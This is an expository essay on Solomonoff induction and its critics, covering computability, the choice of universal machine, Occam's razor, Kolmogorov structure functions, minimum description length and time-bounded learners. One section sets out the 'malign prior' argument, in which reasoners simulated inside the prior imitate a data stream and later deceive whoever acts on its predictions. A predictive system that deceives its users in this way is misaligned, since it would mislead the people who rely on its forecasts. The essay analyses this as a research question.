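A similar argument about functions suggests a way around the problem. Suppose a program could list all the programs $f_1, f_2, \dots$ that return a number for every input. Then a program could also compute $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$, which returns a number for every input but differs from each program on the list, so no program can produce such a list. If the list may include programs that run forever on some inputs, there is no contradiction, because $g$ can be program number $k$ on the list and never return anything for the input $k$.

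Levin's semimeasures do the same for probabilities. A program can list all the lower-semicomputable semimeasures, and their mixture $M$ is also one. We can't run Putnam's construction on $M$, because we would have to decide at each step whether $M(1 \mid x)$ is above 1/2, which is not computable.

In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), Leike and Hutter use the construction to prove that $M$ is not computable. If $M$ were computable, the resulting sequence $z$ would be too, so it would have some positive weight $w$ in the mixture. By dominance, $M$ would give every beginning of $z$ a probability of at least $w$. But each new bit at least halves the probability, so after $t$ bits it is at most $2^{-t}$. If $w$ were $2^{-100}$, these two bounds would contradict each other at $t = 101$.

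Predictions are harder to approximate than $M$ itself. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, and although we can approach both numbers from below, their ratio can move in either direction. Suppose the search has so far found 0.10 for the numerator and 0.20 for the denominator, which gives a prediction of 0.5. Programs that print $x1$ then raise the two numbers to 0.15 and 0.25, and the prediction rises to 0.6. Further programs that print $x0$ raise the denominator to 0.50, and the prediction falls to 0.3. The estimates eventually settle down, but we can never tell how far the current one is from the limit. A function that a program can approximate in this way is called limit-computable.

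Leike and Hutter proved that no algorithm can approximate the predictions from below, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose an algorithm could. We extend the data with ones until the lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2, which must happen because $M$ converges on any sequence that ends in ones forever. Then we write a 0 and start a new run of ones. Repeating this produces a computable sequence on which $M$ infinitely often gives more than 1/2 to a 1 when a 0 follows, which contradicts its convergence on computable sequences. The proof needs lower bounds because a lower bound stays valid once found. With only limit-computability, an estimate that has risen above 1/2 may fall below it again, so we would not know when to write the 0.

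Rescaling the predictions so that they sum to 1 keeps them limit-computable. But Leike and Hutter show that if we remove every program that eventually stops printing, the result is not even limit-computable for some universal machines. To see why, we can take a program that prints another 0 each time a second program halts on the next whole number. It prints forever only if the second program halts on every input, and no algorithm can settle on the right answer to whether this happens for every program, even if it can keep revising its guesses.

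Leike and Hutter regard limit-computability as the minimum for a useful ideal, because an ordinary computer can still approximate it. They describe the approximation as an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. Sterkenburg asks how someone who has to make a prediction today would use it. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the rule and the search together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, it's hard to see in what sense the method is feasible.

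The relative claim that $M$ predicts as well as any possible method is also hard to defend, because $M$'s predictions are not lower-semicomputable and so $M$ falls outside the class of methods it is meant to represent. Enlarging the class to all limit-computable predictors doesn't help, since we can repeat Putnam's construction there with an oracle for the halting problem. Someone who gives up computability altogether has less reason to use semimeasures. A mixture of all computable measures also converges on every computable source, and its probabilities for the next symbol sum to one.

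Putnam also wanted a language rich enough for all of empirical science, which makes the conflict sharper. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine a 1982 framework by Gaifman and Snir that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, because it could then also define which sentences are true, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula can do that. Gaifman and Snir therefore require definability only for simple combinations of observations. $M$ has a similar restriction, since it is defined only for finite strings of data. Mercier and colleagues object that restricting definability this way gives up the sentences that were the reason for wanting a richer language. When they replace truth with provability, a formula can define the probabilities, but still no program can compute them.

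### Choosing the machine after seeing the data

The constant in the invariance theorem holds for all strings once we have fixed the two machines. But for any given string, we can choose a machine that gives that string almost any complexity.

Let $x$ be the million coin flips from earlier, and let $U$ be an ordinary universal machine. Let $U'$ be a machine that prints $x$ and halts if its input begins with 1, and runs $U$ on the rest of the input if it begins with 0. $U'$ is also universal, because every program for $U$ runs on it with one extra bit, a 0, at the front. The complexity of $x$ is close to a million bits on $U$ and one bit on $U'$. This is consistent with the theorem, because a translator from $U'$ to $U$ has to contain $x$.

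The same trick controls predictions. Suppose the data so far are 0101010101, and someone wants the prior to predict a 1 next. They can choose a monotone machine that prints 0101010101 followed by ones forever if its input begins with 1, and runs $U$ on the rest of the input if it begins with 0. If the original $M$ gives the data a probability of 0.001, the new prior gives them $0.5 + 0.0005$. At least 0.5 of that belongs to a continuation with 1, so the predicted probability of a 1 is above 0.999.

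Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), reply that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. In the example, if the next bit is 0, the added program drops out and all later predictions are exactly those of the original $M$. The odd machine then adds a one-time log loss of about 10 bits. They also suggest putting prior knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the data. Predictions then always start from a long string, so the choice of machine makes little difference.

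This is a good answer to someone who worries about a machine fixed in advance, but it doesn't tell us which machine to fix. We could just as easily have built the odd machine around the whole of science plus the ten new digits, and it would have given the same bad prediction. The predictions of two universal priors converge with probability 1 when the data come from a computable source, but Sterkenburg notes that for each pair there are other sequences on which they never converge.

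A definition of a natural machine would remove the problem. We could pick the machine with the shortest description, but we would first need a language for measuring description length. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that there is no agreed formal definition, and that asking for a natural way of encoding data only restates the difficulty. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), the physicist Markus Müller started from the idea that an unnatural machine should be hard for other machines to emulate. He let universal machines emulate one another at random and looked for a stable distribution over them, which would have given the natural machines more weight. He proved that no such distribution exists for the set of all machines. Restricting the set can help, but the restriction then has to be justified.

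### Approximations do not inherit the guarantee

Defenders answer that the choice of machine stops mattering with enough data, and that computable approximations make up for the fact that we can't compute $M$. Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that these answers conflict, because the computable approximations need not converge.

Approximations to $M$ usually limit the length of programs and the number of steps they run. Sterkenburg observes that for *any* computable predictor, we can design a universal machine and choose limits so that only the source corresponding to that predictor fits within them. Laplace's rule and a predictor that expects alternating digits are therefore both approximations to Solomonoff induction, each for some machine and some limits, yet their predictions on 101010… never converge. The choice of machine is harmless only with the full $M$,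 which nobody can use, so anyone who uses an approximation has to justify their choice of machine.

If a program raises the limits as the data come in, the whole procedure is still a single computable predictor, so Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence on which it fails. Another approximation may well predict that sequence perfectly.

I don't think the dilemma makes approximations useless, though it does shrink what their users can claim.

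Two bounded mixtures still converge to the same predictions if both contain the true source, so the choice of machine is harmless in that case. The choice matters when only one mixture contains the true source.

Solomonoff called his theory a kind of "gold standard" for induction systems, an ideal that practical methods should approach. Defenders can say, apparently rightly, that a machine rigged to favour Laplace's rule is a poor place to start, and that with an ordinary programming language most predictors would not count as good approximations. But the guarantee holds for every universal machine, so it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary language. Sterkenburg concludes that any argument for a particular machine is an argument for a particular inductive bias, a tendency to favour some hypotheses over others before seeing data.

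### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simple explanations, and Solomonoff's theory seems to turn it into a theorem. Its random input makes all programs of the same length equally likely. Rathmanner and Hutter connect this with the principle of indifference, the old rule of giving equal probabilities to alternatives when we have no reason to favour any. Short programs still get more weight, and the resulting predictor succeeds on every computable source. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, say that Solomonoff's proposal "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction.

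Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that this reasoning cannot justify the razor. The proof of convergence uses dominance, which requires only that every source have a positive weight. If the fair coin has a 3-bit codeword and some elaborate source has a 1,000-bit one, swapping their weights changes the regret bound to 1,000 bits for the coin and 3 bits for the elaborate source, but the predictor still converges on both. Some universal machine yields exactly these swapped weights.

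We can even define a universal prior without making shorter inputs more probable. If the input bits come from a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, an input of ten ones has a probability of about 0.35, while an input of three zeros has a probability of 0.001. Yet by Sterkenburg's representation theorem, this biased coin and a fair coin give the same set of priors when we consider all universal machines.

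There is something to say on the other side. The weights of infinitely many sources have to sum to at most 1, so fewer than a thousand sources can have a weight above 1/1,000. Any prior over all computable sources must therefore treat nearly all of the complicated ones as improbable. Moreover, the weights $2^{-K}$ are as large as possible in a certain sense. For any other weights $w$ that a program can approach from below, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that

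$$2^{-K(i)} \ge c\, w(i)$$

for every source $i$, by the reasoning behind Levin's coding theorem. Someone who prefers other weights can thus beat the length-based ones by at most a constant number of bits, whatever the source.

But this constant makes the inequality too weak for the way scientists use the razor, which is to choose between two or three rival hypotheses. For any finite number of hypotheses, the inequality permits any order of preference. The swapped weights above satisfy it too, with $c$ around $2^{-997}$. The inequality guarantees a preference for simplicity only in the long run of an infinite list, and every prior on such a list has that preference.

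On Sterkenburg's account, the theory's real assumption is effectiveness, roughly that a computable process generates the data. This is a substantive but very weak claim about the world. His doctoral thesis, *Universal prediction* (2018), also calls the notion of simplicity as compressibility problematic in itself. Since codes and probabilities are interchangeable, every predictor favours the strings that its own code makes short, and so has a "simplicity bias" of some kind. Saying that a learner prefers simple hypotheses is informative only if we specify which code we are using to measure simplicity. Sterkenburg also makes this point against recent work on neural networks.

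### Programs that contain reasoners

Even if we had settled on a machine and could compute $M$, the programs with the most weight in it might not describe the process we had in mind. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* People now usually discuss it under the title of Mark Xu's 2020 post, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

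Suppose the data come from a camera. We would expect their description to specify the laws of physics and then the camera's place in the universe. With invented numbers, the laws might take 400 bits and the place 600. Another program could simulate a different universe with simpler laws, which take 300 bits, and output whatever appears at some easily described location there, which takes another 100. If intelligent beings evolve in that universe, they might realise that programs like the one simulating them contribute to $M$, and that somebody elsewhere may be using $M$ to make decisions. They could influence those decisions by controlling what appears at that location.

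To influence our predictions, the simulated beings have to reproduce our camera's data. They can't know which of many possible data streams to imitate, so they have to spread their effort over many of them, but they can concentrate on streams that matter, such as those on which someone bases large decisions. If one in $2^{200}$ of the streams they imitate is our camera's, picking it out takes 200 bits, and the total is 600 bits, compared with 1,000 for the direct description. Their description then has $2^{400}$ times as much weight as the direct one. They predict the camera's data correctly for years, then change the output when they choose.

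The convergence theorem doesn't exclude this. When the prediction proves false, the program drops out of the mixture and $M$ loses about 400 bits, well within the 1,000 that the regret bound allows. The bound limits total log loss and doesn't weight predictions by their consequences.

Most of the replies dispute the estimates of the two program lengths. Nobody has calculated either length, and the beings must work out our physics and our camera's surroundings well enough to match the data bit for bit. A direct description could also be shorter if it identified the camera as a data stream on which somebody bases large decisions. But it would have to state that criterion, while the beings can arrive at it by reasoning, without making their program longer.

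Others point out that $M$ does not penalise computing time, so a universe whose inhabitants simulate ours is penalised only for the length of its description. A prior that penalised long computations would give such nested simulations much less weight. Since nobody can compute $M$, nobody acts on it, so the beings have little to gain. On this view, the argument matters only for approximations with enough computing power to simulate whole worlds.

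A more radical reply is to accept the conclusion. Someone whose prior is $M$ should believe that their data probably come from such a simulation, so the predictions are correct by their own standards. This defends the inference as consistent, but anyone who wants to know what a physical camera will record next still gets the wrong answer.

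## Separating the rule from the noise: structure functions and minimum description length, 1974 to now

Solomonoff's mixture predicts the next symbol without separating the regularities in the data from the noise. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't separate them either, because the shortest program for a noisy string must also reproduce the noise.

A 1,000-bit string might alternate between 0 and 1 except at 50 random positions (5%), where noise has flipped the bit. About half of the bits are still ones, so a code based on the frequency of ones needs about 1,000 bits. Someone who knows the alternating rule only has to encode the flips. A code that gives each position a 5% chance of a flip uses $\log(1/0.05) = 4.32$ bits for each flip and 0.074 bits for every other position, or 286 bits in all. Describing the rule and the flip rate takes a few tens of bits more.

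$K(x)$ is therefore around 320 bits. But 320 coin flips have about the same complexity, and they contain no rule. We want to know how many of the 320 bits for $x$ describe a rule.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed using finite sets as models. A set $S$ that contains $x$ stands for the hypothesis that $x$ is an ordinary member of $S$. The complexity $K(S)$ is the length of the shortest program that lists all the members and halts. We can then describe $x$ with a two-part code, which consists of the program for $S$ and the position of $x$ in the list. The position takes $\log|S|$ bits, so

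$$K(x) \le K(S) + \log|S| + O(1).$$

The structure function gives the size of the smallest such set when we limit the set's complexity to $\alpha$ bits:

$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log|S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha\}.$$

For the alternating string, with invented but plausible complexities, some candidate sets are:

| Set | $K(S)$ | $\log\lvert S\rvert$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
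| Those with as many ones as $x$ | 30 | 995 | 1,025 |
| Those that differ from strict alternation in exactly 50 places | 40 | 282 | 322 |
| Only $x$ itself | 322 | 0 | 322 |

(The 282 is the logarithm of the number of ways to choose 50 positions out of 1,000. The earlier code needs 286 bits because it also leaves room for other numbers of flips.)

As the model grows from 20 to 40 bits, the structure function drops from 1,000 to 282 bits. After that, it falls by only one bit for each bit we add to the model. We can always cut the set in half and specify which half contains $x$, which makes the model one bit longer and the position one bit shorter. Their sum stays at $K(x)$, apart from a small overhead for stating how many times we have cut.

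A set is a sufficient statistic for $x$ if its two-part code is as short as $K(x)$, to within a small allowance $c$. The simplest such set is the minimal sufficient statistic, which in the example is the set with exactly 50 flips. Vereshchagin and Vitányi write in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that simpler models underfit the data, while more complex ones only model more and more of the noise.

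In this precise sense, the statistic is the latent structure of the data. The set captures what $x$ has in common with its other typical members, and the position of $x$ in the list has no regularity left to compress. A random member of the set would be another alternating string with 50 flips in other places. Vereshchagin and Vitányi compare this to sending a picture of rain over a slow channel, where the sender transmits that it shows rain and the receiver places the drops at random.

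They measure how typical $x$ is of a set by its randomness deficiency,

$$\delta(x \mid S) = \log|S| - K(x \mid S),$$

where $K(x \mid S)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $S$. In the set of all 1,000-bit strings, the alternating string has a deficiency of about 700 bits. In the set with exactly 50 flips, its deficiency is close to zero. The aim is a set in which the data are typical, whether or not it corresponds to the true source. A fair coin could in principle produce 100,000 zeros in a row, but a method that named the fair coin as the source of those zeros would be a bad method even if it happened to be right.

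Typicality alone is not enough. If we remove another randomly chosen string from the set with 50 flips, $x$ is still typical of what remains. But a program for the new set must specify the missing string, so the set's complexity rises from 40 to about 322 bits. The two-part code grows to about 604 bits, so its length reveals the useless detail.

Kolmogorov left only a short abstract on the structure function, and the information theorist Tom Cover remembered spending long hours on the motivation for it. Why look for the smallest set and not the one in which $x$ is most typical? Vereshchagin and Vitányi answered this by proving that the two goals nearly coincide. The lowest deficiency that any set of complexity at most $\alpha$ can achieve is

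$$h_x(\alpha) + \alpha - K(x),$$

up to terms that grow like the logarithm of the length of $x$. The smallest set is therefore also one of which $x$ is about as typical as possible. This matters because no program can approximate the lowest deficiency from above or from below, whereas a search through all programs can approach $h_x$ from above. Each shorter two-part code it finds gives a better guarantee of fit.

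### Sophistication and logical depth

Moshe Koppel (1988) used programs instead of sets as models. A total program, meaning one that halts on every input, produces $x$ from an input string. The sophistication of $x$ is the length of the shortest total program for which the combined length of program and input is within $c$ bits of $K(x)$. This is essentially the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic, or about 40 bits in the example.

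The model must be total because otherwise, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains, a tiny universal interpreter could serve as the model for every string, with all the information in the input. Universal interpreters aren't total, because they run forever on some inputs.

A string of 1,000 coin flips has high complexity but almost no sophistication, since a simple model (all strings of that length) fits it. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) notes that this holds for most strings, as it should for a measure meant to ignore noise. But sophistication can never exceed $K(x)$ by more than a constant, so it is also small for a million digits of pi, even though they take many steps to compute.

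Charles Bennett's logical depth (1988) measures that work. The depth of $x$ is the least time in which any program prints it, counting only programs that can't be compressed by more than $s$ bits. Bennett first considered using only the shortest program, but its running time can change drastically with the choice of machine. For a million digits of pi, a program that stores the digits verbatim runs fast but is too compressible to count, so the programs that count have to calculate the digits. For coin flips, the verbatim program is fast and incompressible, so the string is shallow. The noisy alternating string is shallow too, since a program can quickly write out the alternation and flip the noisy bits.

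Bennett's example is a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the initial conditions, but it saves its owner from having to calculate the positions.

Depth and sophistication are closely related if we measure time on an extreme scale. Let $B(m)$ be the largest whole number with complexity at most $m$, a function that grows faster than any computable one. For each $i$, we can plot how much longer than $K(x)$ a program must be to print $x$ within $B(i)$ steps. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) report in *Algorithmic statistics* that this curve is the structure function's curve in other coordinates, with logarithmic precision. On this scale pi is shallow, because its digits can be printed in a computable number of steps. The equivalence therefore concerns running times far beyond anything practical.

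### Weaknesses of the ideal theory

Sophistication depends on the allowance $c$. Suppose the flips in the alternating string contain a slight regularity, so that $K(x)$ is five bits less than the length of the two-part code with the 40-bit model. This model qualifies with an allowance of five bits but not with four, where the next model to qualify might be $x$ itself, with a complexity of over 300 bits. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) credits Antunes and Fortnow (2009) with a more stable version, coarse sophistication, which adds $c$ to the model's length as a penalty and chooses the smallest total. The 40-bit model then scores 45, compared with over 300 for $x$ itself. But *m-sophistication* (2010) proves that no program can approximate coarse sophistication from above or below, even with a large margin of error.

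Logarithmic error terms are also a problem. In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács, Tromp and Vitányi use more precise bounds because these terms can outweigh everything else in the result when the data are highly regular. For $n = 1{,}000$, an error of $4\log n$ would be about 40 bits, as large as the entire alternating rule.

Even when the errors are small, the minimal statistic may not contain the structure we care about. Gács and colleagues give the example of a painting, where the relevant information might be the image, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on our interest. The formal definition fixes this choice regardless of our interest. Suppose a source draws a random block of 100 bits, repeats it ten times and flips 50 of the resulting 1,000 bits. A set built around this particular block might take 150 bits to describe, and locating the string in it takes another 282. A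 set that allows *any* block takes only 50 bits to describe, but locating the string takes 382. Both total 432 bits, so the simpler set is the minimal statistic. It contains the rule "repeat a block of 100 bits" but not the block itself, which counts as noise even though it is needed to predict the next 100 bits.

Vereshchagin and Shen discuss a more serious difficulty, which they say "looks like a failure". A program can list all strings of complexity at most $m$ in the order in which it finds them. We can cut this list into segments whose sizes are powers of two, following the binary digits of the total number of strings. The segment that contains $x$ is a model of $x$, and for any other model of $x$ some such segment is about as good or better. But a segment of complexity $i$ carries essentially the same information as the number of strings with complexity at most $i$, which depends on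 which programs halt and has nothing to do with $x$. So removing the noise from two unrelated old recordings by this method could leave the same "structure" in both.

For the 40-bit alternating rule, the logarithmic terms hide this effect. It matters for strings whose minimal statistic is much more complex than the logarithm of their length. Such strings exist because the structure function can take almost any shape consistent with its definition. The extreme cases are non-stochastic strings, for which no simple set is a good model.

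We are unlikely to meet them in data from a source with a short description. If we sample $x$ from a distribution $P$, the chance that its deficiency relative to $P$ exceeds $c$ bits is at most $2^{-c}$, so a short description of $P$ is almost always a good model for $x$. Levin told Vereshchagin and Vitányi that he never published on the subject because he doubted that strings with significant information about the halting problem could exist in the world.

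Vereshchagin and Shen consider restricting the class of models to bring the theory closer to practice. A time limit is another natural restriction, but simply adding it to the definition of sophistication makes sophistication constant for all strings. Work on time-limited learners therefore needs other definitions.

### Minimum description length

Minimum description length (MDL) keeps the two-part code but replaces shortest programs with computable codes. A statistician lists candidate models, gives each a codeword, and chooses the model with the shortest total length for its codeword and the data encoded using that model.

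In 1968, Chris Wallace and David Boulton used description length to choose how to sort things into classes, in a method that later became minimum message length. They recorded each thing's class, the average properties of every class, and each thing's deviation from its class average, and chose the classification that gave the shortest record. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) dates MDL to Jorma Rissanen's 1978 paper "Modeling by shortest data description". Rissanen used description length to choose both the form of a model, such as how many earlier symbols a prediction depends on, and the values of its parameters, such as the probabilities used in that prediction.

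For the alternating string, suppose that naming the four model forms below takes 10, 20, 30 and 30 bits, and that stating each rate takes 7 bits, enough for a whole percentage.

| Model | Model bits | Data bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of ones | 17 | 1,000 | 1,017 |
| Frequencies given the previous bit | 34 | 453 | 487 |
| Alternation with random flips | 37 | 286 | 323 |
| Alternation with a list of all 50 flips | 540 | 0 | 540 |

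The model that predicts each bit from the previous one gives equal neighbours a low probability, because they are rare. But an isolated flip makes two pairs of neighbours equal, so most flips add extra bits to this model's code length twice. If the statistician hadn't thought of alternation as a rule, MDL would have chosen this model, which matches the statistics of pairs without containing the procedure that generated the data.

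Adding a list of the flipped positions to the rule accounts for every bit but makes the total description longer. Naming one flipped position takes 10 bits, while removing that flip from the data part saves only about 4. A code that ignores the order of the 50 positions shortens the list by 214 bits, but this only brings the total down to about that of alternation with random flips, because the same information has moved from the data part into the model. The longer rule also predicts new data less accurately. On another 1,000 bits from the same source, simple alternation would be wrong in about 50 places, and the rule with the old exceptions would be wrong in about 95.

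Some additions to the rule shorten the total description. If the flips included the positions 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, a clause stating this pattern would take 20 bits and save about 42. Under MDL, the statistician would accept the clause, probably rightly. If the flips are independent with a 5% rate, the chance that *any* addition to the rule saves more than $k$ bits net is at most $2^{-k}$, however many she tries. This is because her code has to be prefix-free, so by the Kraft inequality she can't give short codewords to many additions.

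The same bit counting determines how precisely to state the flip rate. An error of half a percentage point adds less than half a bit to the encoding of the whole string, so more decimal places would add more bits than they remove.

The data part of a two-part description should have length $-\log P(x)$ for a model $P$, even though $K(x \mid P)$ can be shorter. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that with $K(x \mid P)$, the total length can fail to show how well the model fits the data. For a string of zeros, the fair coin and the source that only prints zeros would both get a very short total, since a program can print the zeros without using the model. With $-\log P(x)$, the data part takes one bit per digit under the fair coin and no bits under the other source.

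**Refined codes.** A two-part code wastes some of its codewords, because it can encode the same string once with a rate of 5% and again with a rate of 6%. Later forms of MDL use a single code for a whole family of distributions $P_\theta$. One such code, normalized maximum likelihood, comes from the distribution

$$\bar P(x) = \frac{\max_\theta P_\theta(x)}{\sum_y \max_\theta P_\theta(y)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of the data under the member of the family that fits them best, and the sum runs over all possible data of the same length. The code's regret relative to this best member is the logarithm of the sum for every sequence, and no other code has a smaller worst-case regret. For 1,000 flips with an unknown rate, the sum is about 40 and the regret about 5.3 bits. Encoding the flips and rate together then takes about 292 bits, compared with 293 for the two-part code. The saving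 is small here but can matter when models have many parameters and there are few data.

Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, describe MDL as extending both Bayesian methods and penalized likelihood, which subtracts a penalty for complexity from a model's fit. In place of priors and penalties, they use more general "luckiness functions". For instance, a statistician who hopes for clean data can favour low flip rates, which gives her a shorter code if she is lucky and a longer one if the data are noisy.

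### What MDL guarantees

The choice of code is an assumption about the data. Alternation with random flips takes 20 more bits to describe than the frequency model but saves about 0.71 bits for each bit of data, so its total description is shorter after 28 bits of data. In a language where the rule takes 700 more bits to describe than the frequency model, that would require about 980 bits of data. This is the choice-of-machine problem again, though MDL at least requires the statistician to write down her code. The problem is harder for a neural network, because the first part of the description has to encode the weights.

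If a finite list of models contains the true source, and every rival needs a fixed number of extra bits per symbol to describe the data, MDL eventually picks the true source, whatever the lengths of the codewords assigned to the models. The guarantee weakens when every model on the list is wrong. MDL still selects the model that gives the shortest description, but that model may not make the fewest mistakes.

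In classification, for example, a two-part code states a rule that predicts labels from inputs, then corrects the labels the rule gets wrong. Such a code suits errors that are equally likely on every input, but real errors may be more common on some inputs than on others. Grünwald and Langford showed in 2004 that MDL can then select rules with a higher error rate than the best one available, even if the best rule has a short description and the data grow without limit. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (2025) treats this failure as a form of overfitting. The paper multiplies the length of the rule's description by a factor $\lambda$, where $\lambda = 1$ gives the ordinary two-part code, and studies how the error that remains with unlimited data depends on $\lambda$. In Grünwald and Langford's setting, the ordinary code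 penalises complex rules too little.

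## Learners with limited computing time, 1973 to now

MDL uses computable codes but ignores computing time, so a code that takes a century to decode scores the same as an equally short one that takes a second. A learner with a deadline can use a short description only if she can find it and run it in time, and finding it can be far harder than running it.

### Universal search

In 1973 Levin described a search through all programs that takes their running time into account. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a factor of a large number. The search works in phases, because some programs never stop. In phase $k$, every program of length $l \le k$ runs for $2^{k-l}$ steps, and we check whatever it prints. If nothing passes, the next phase restarts the programs and gives each one twice as much time.

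| Phase | Steps for a 3-bit program | Steps for a 10-bit program | Steps for a 15-bit program | Limit for all programs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| 10 | 128 | 1 | 0 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 4,096 | 32 | 1 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 131,072 | 1,024 | 32 | 1,048,576 |

By the Kraft inequality, phase $k$ takes at most $2^k$ steps in total, which gives the last column. A 3-bit program that needs 100,000 steps, a 10-bit program that needs 1,000 and a 15-bit program that needs 20 would all finish in phase 20. By the end of that phase, the whole search has taken at most about 2.1 million steps. In general, if a program of length $l$ finds and checks an answer in $t$ steps, the search succeeds within $4 \cdot 2^l \cdot t$ steps.

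The factor $4 \cdot 2^l$ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so universal search is as fast as the best program for that problem, up to a constant. But for a program of only 100 bits, the constant is about $5 \times 10^{30}$.

The three programs above finish together because the schedule trades length against time, with one bit worth a doubling of the running time. The complexity measure Kt makes the same trade:

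$$Kt(x) = \min_p\,\{\, l(p) + \log t : p \text{ prints } x \text{ in } t \text{ steps}\,\}.$$

If a 3,000-bit program prints a million digits of pi in $10^{12}$ steps, the running time adds about 40 bits to Kt. Unlike $K$, Kt is computable. A program that prints a string $x$ verbatim gives an upper limit on Kt, and only finitely many combinations of program and running time could give a lower value, so we can try them all. For a string of 1,000 coin flips, however, trying them all takes on the order of $2^{1000}$ steps.

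### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this schedule into a prior in 2002. His speed prior is the probability of getting $x$ if we pick phase $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, feed the machine random bits, and allow each program only the time it has in that phase:

$$S(x) = \sum_{k} 2^{-k} \sum_{p\ \text{prints}\ x\ \text{in phase}\ k} 2^{-l(p)}.$$

A program of length $l$ that needs $t$ steps contributes from phase $\lceil l + \log t \rceil$ onwards, so its total weight is at least $2^{-2l}/t$. In Solomonoff's prior $M$, its weight would be $2^{-l}$, however slow it was.

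We can calculate the speed prior $S$ to any precision, since all phases after phase $k$ together add at most $2^{-k}$, but its regret bound is weaker than that of $M$. Relative to a program of $l$ bits that generates the sequence in $t$ steps, the regret of $M$ is at most $l$ bits however long the sequence gets, while that of $S$ is at most $2l + \log t$, which grows with the sequence. If the 3,000-bit program for pi takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ digits, the bound for $S$ is 6,040 bits for a million digits and 6,060 for a billion. The loss per digit is still negligible, but the bound on the total keeps growing, whereas Solomonoff's convergence theorem gives a fixed limit. For a program whose running time doubles with every digit, the bound grows by a bit per digit and so guarantees nothing.

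The speed prior also predicts noisy sources poorly. A program for a sequence of coin tosses has to contain the tosses in coded form, and the speed prior counts the program's whole length twice, including this part. This roughly squares the probabilities and rescales them. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the predicted probability of heads moves from 0.9 towards $0.81/(0.81+0.01)$, or about 0.99. Weights of $2^{-l}/t$, which match Kt, avoid this double counting.

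Putnam's construction defeats the speed prior, as it does every computable predictor. But a program that builds the defeating sequence has to evaluate the prior at each step, which takes exponentially long, so nobody could generate that sequence quickly. Cryptography shows that a learner who cares only about fast programs can still lose a lot.

### A generator with a secret seed

A pseudo-random generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long one that looks random. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the secret key. Such a generator might stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits.

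A short program can print the output. It contains the generator's code, the seed and the number of bits to print, so the output's complexity $K$ is at most 256 + 28 bits plus a constant for the code. The program is also fast, so Kt is hardly larger (100 million steps would add 27 bits).

A learner with unlimited time can predict the generator's output by trying all $2^{256}$ seeds. After about 300 bits, almost certainly only one seed still fits, so she can compute every later bit. A machine that tests $10^{18}$ seeds per second would need about $4 \times 10^{51}$ years to try them all.

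Exhaustive search might not be the only way, of course. The definition of a cryptographic generator rules out every efficient shortcut. It requires that for every efficient test $A$, the probabilities

$$\Pr[A(\text{generator's output}) = 1] \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[A(\text{coin flips}) = 1]$$

differ by a negligible amount, one that shrinks faster than $1/k^c$ for every $c$ as the seed length $k$ grows. "Efficient" means polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A good predictor would be such a test. If a fast program guessed 51% of the generator's bits correctly, we could run it on a string of unknown origin and count its hits. We would expect 510,000 on the generator's output and 500,000 on coin flips, where the standard deviation is only 500. Since no efficient test can tell the two apart, no fast predictor does noticeably better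 than guessing.

Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but they do if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it on more than a negligible share of random inputs. Most of modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist. This assumption guarantees only families of generators with longer and longer seeds, so for one generator with a 256-bit seed we have to rely on estimates of how many steps the best attack would take.

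Levin's Kt counts the running time of a program but not the time it takes to find that program. A program that already contains the right seed runs fast, so Kt leaves out the slow part, which is the search for the seed.

### Complex behaviour as probability

Fortnow (2026) proves in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that a fast learner should treat the generator's output as coin flips. If an efficiently computable model predicts the generator's output on random seeds at least as well as the uniform distribution over strings of $n$ bits does, then the model is itself almost exactly uniform.

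The proof looks at how many more bits the model needs for a string than the uniform code:

$$f(x) = \log\frac{1}{\mu(x)} - n.$$

1. On the generator's output, the average of $f$ is at most zero, because the model does at least as well as the uniform distribution there.
2. An efficient program can calculate $f$. If its average on coin flips were noticeably different, $f$ would give us a test that separates the two sources. So the averages are nearly equal.
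3. On coin flips, the average of $f$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $U$ from $\mu$, which is never negative.

The divergence is therefore at most negligible, and it is zero only if $\mu$ equals $U$. Step 2 requires $f to be polynomially bounded, so the theorem assumes that the model gives every string some minimum probability. Without that assumption, the model is still statistically close to uniform.

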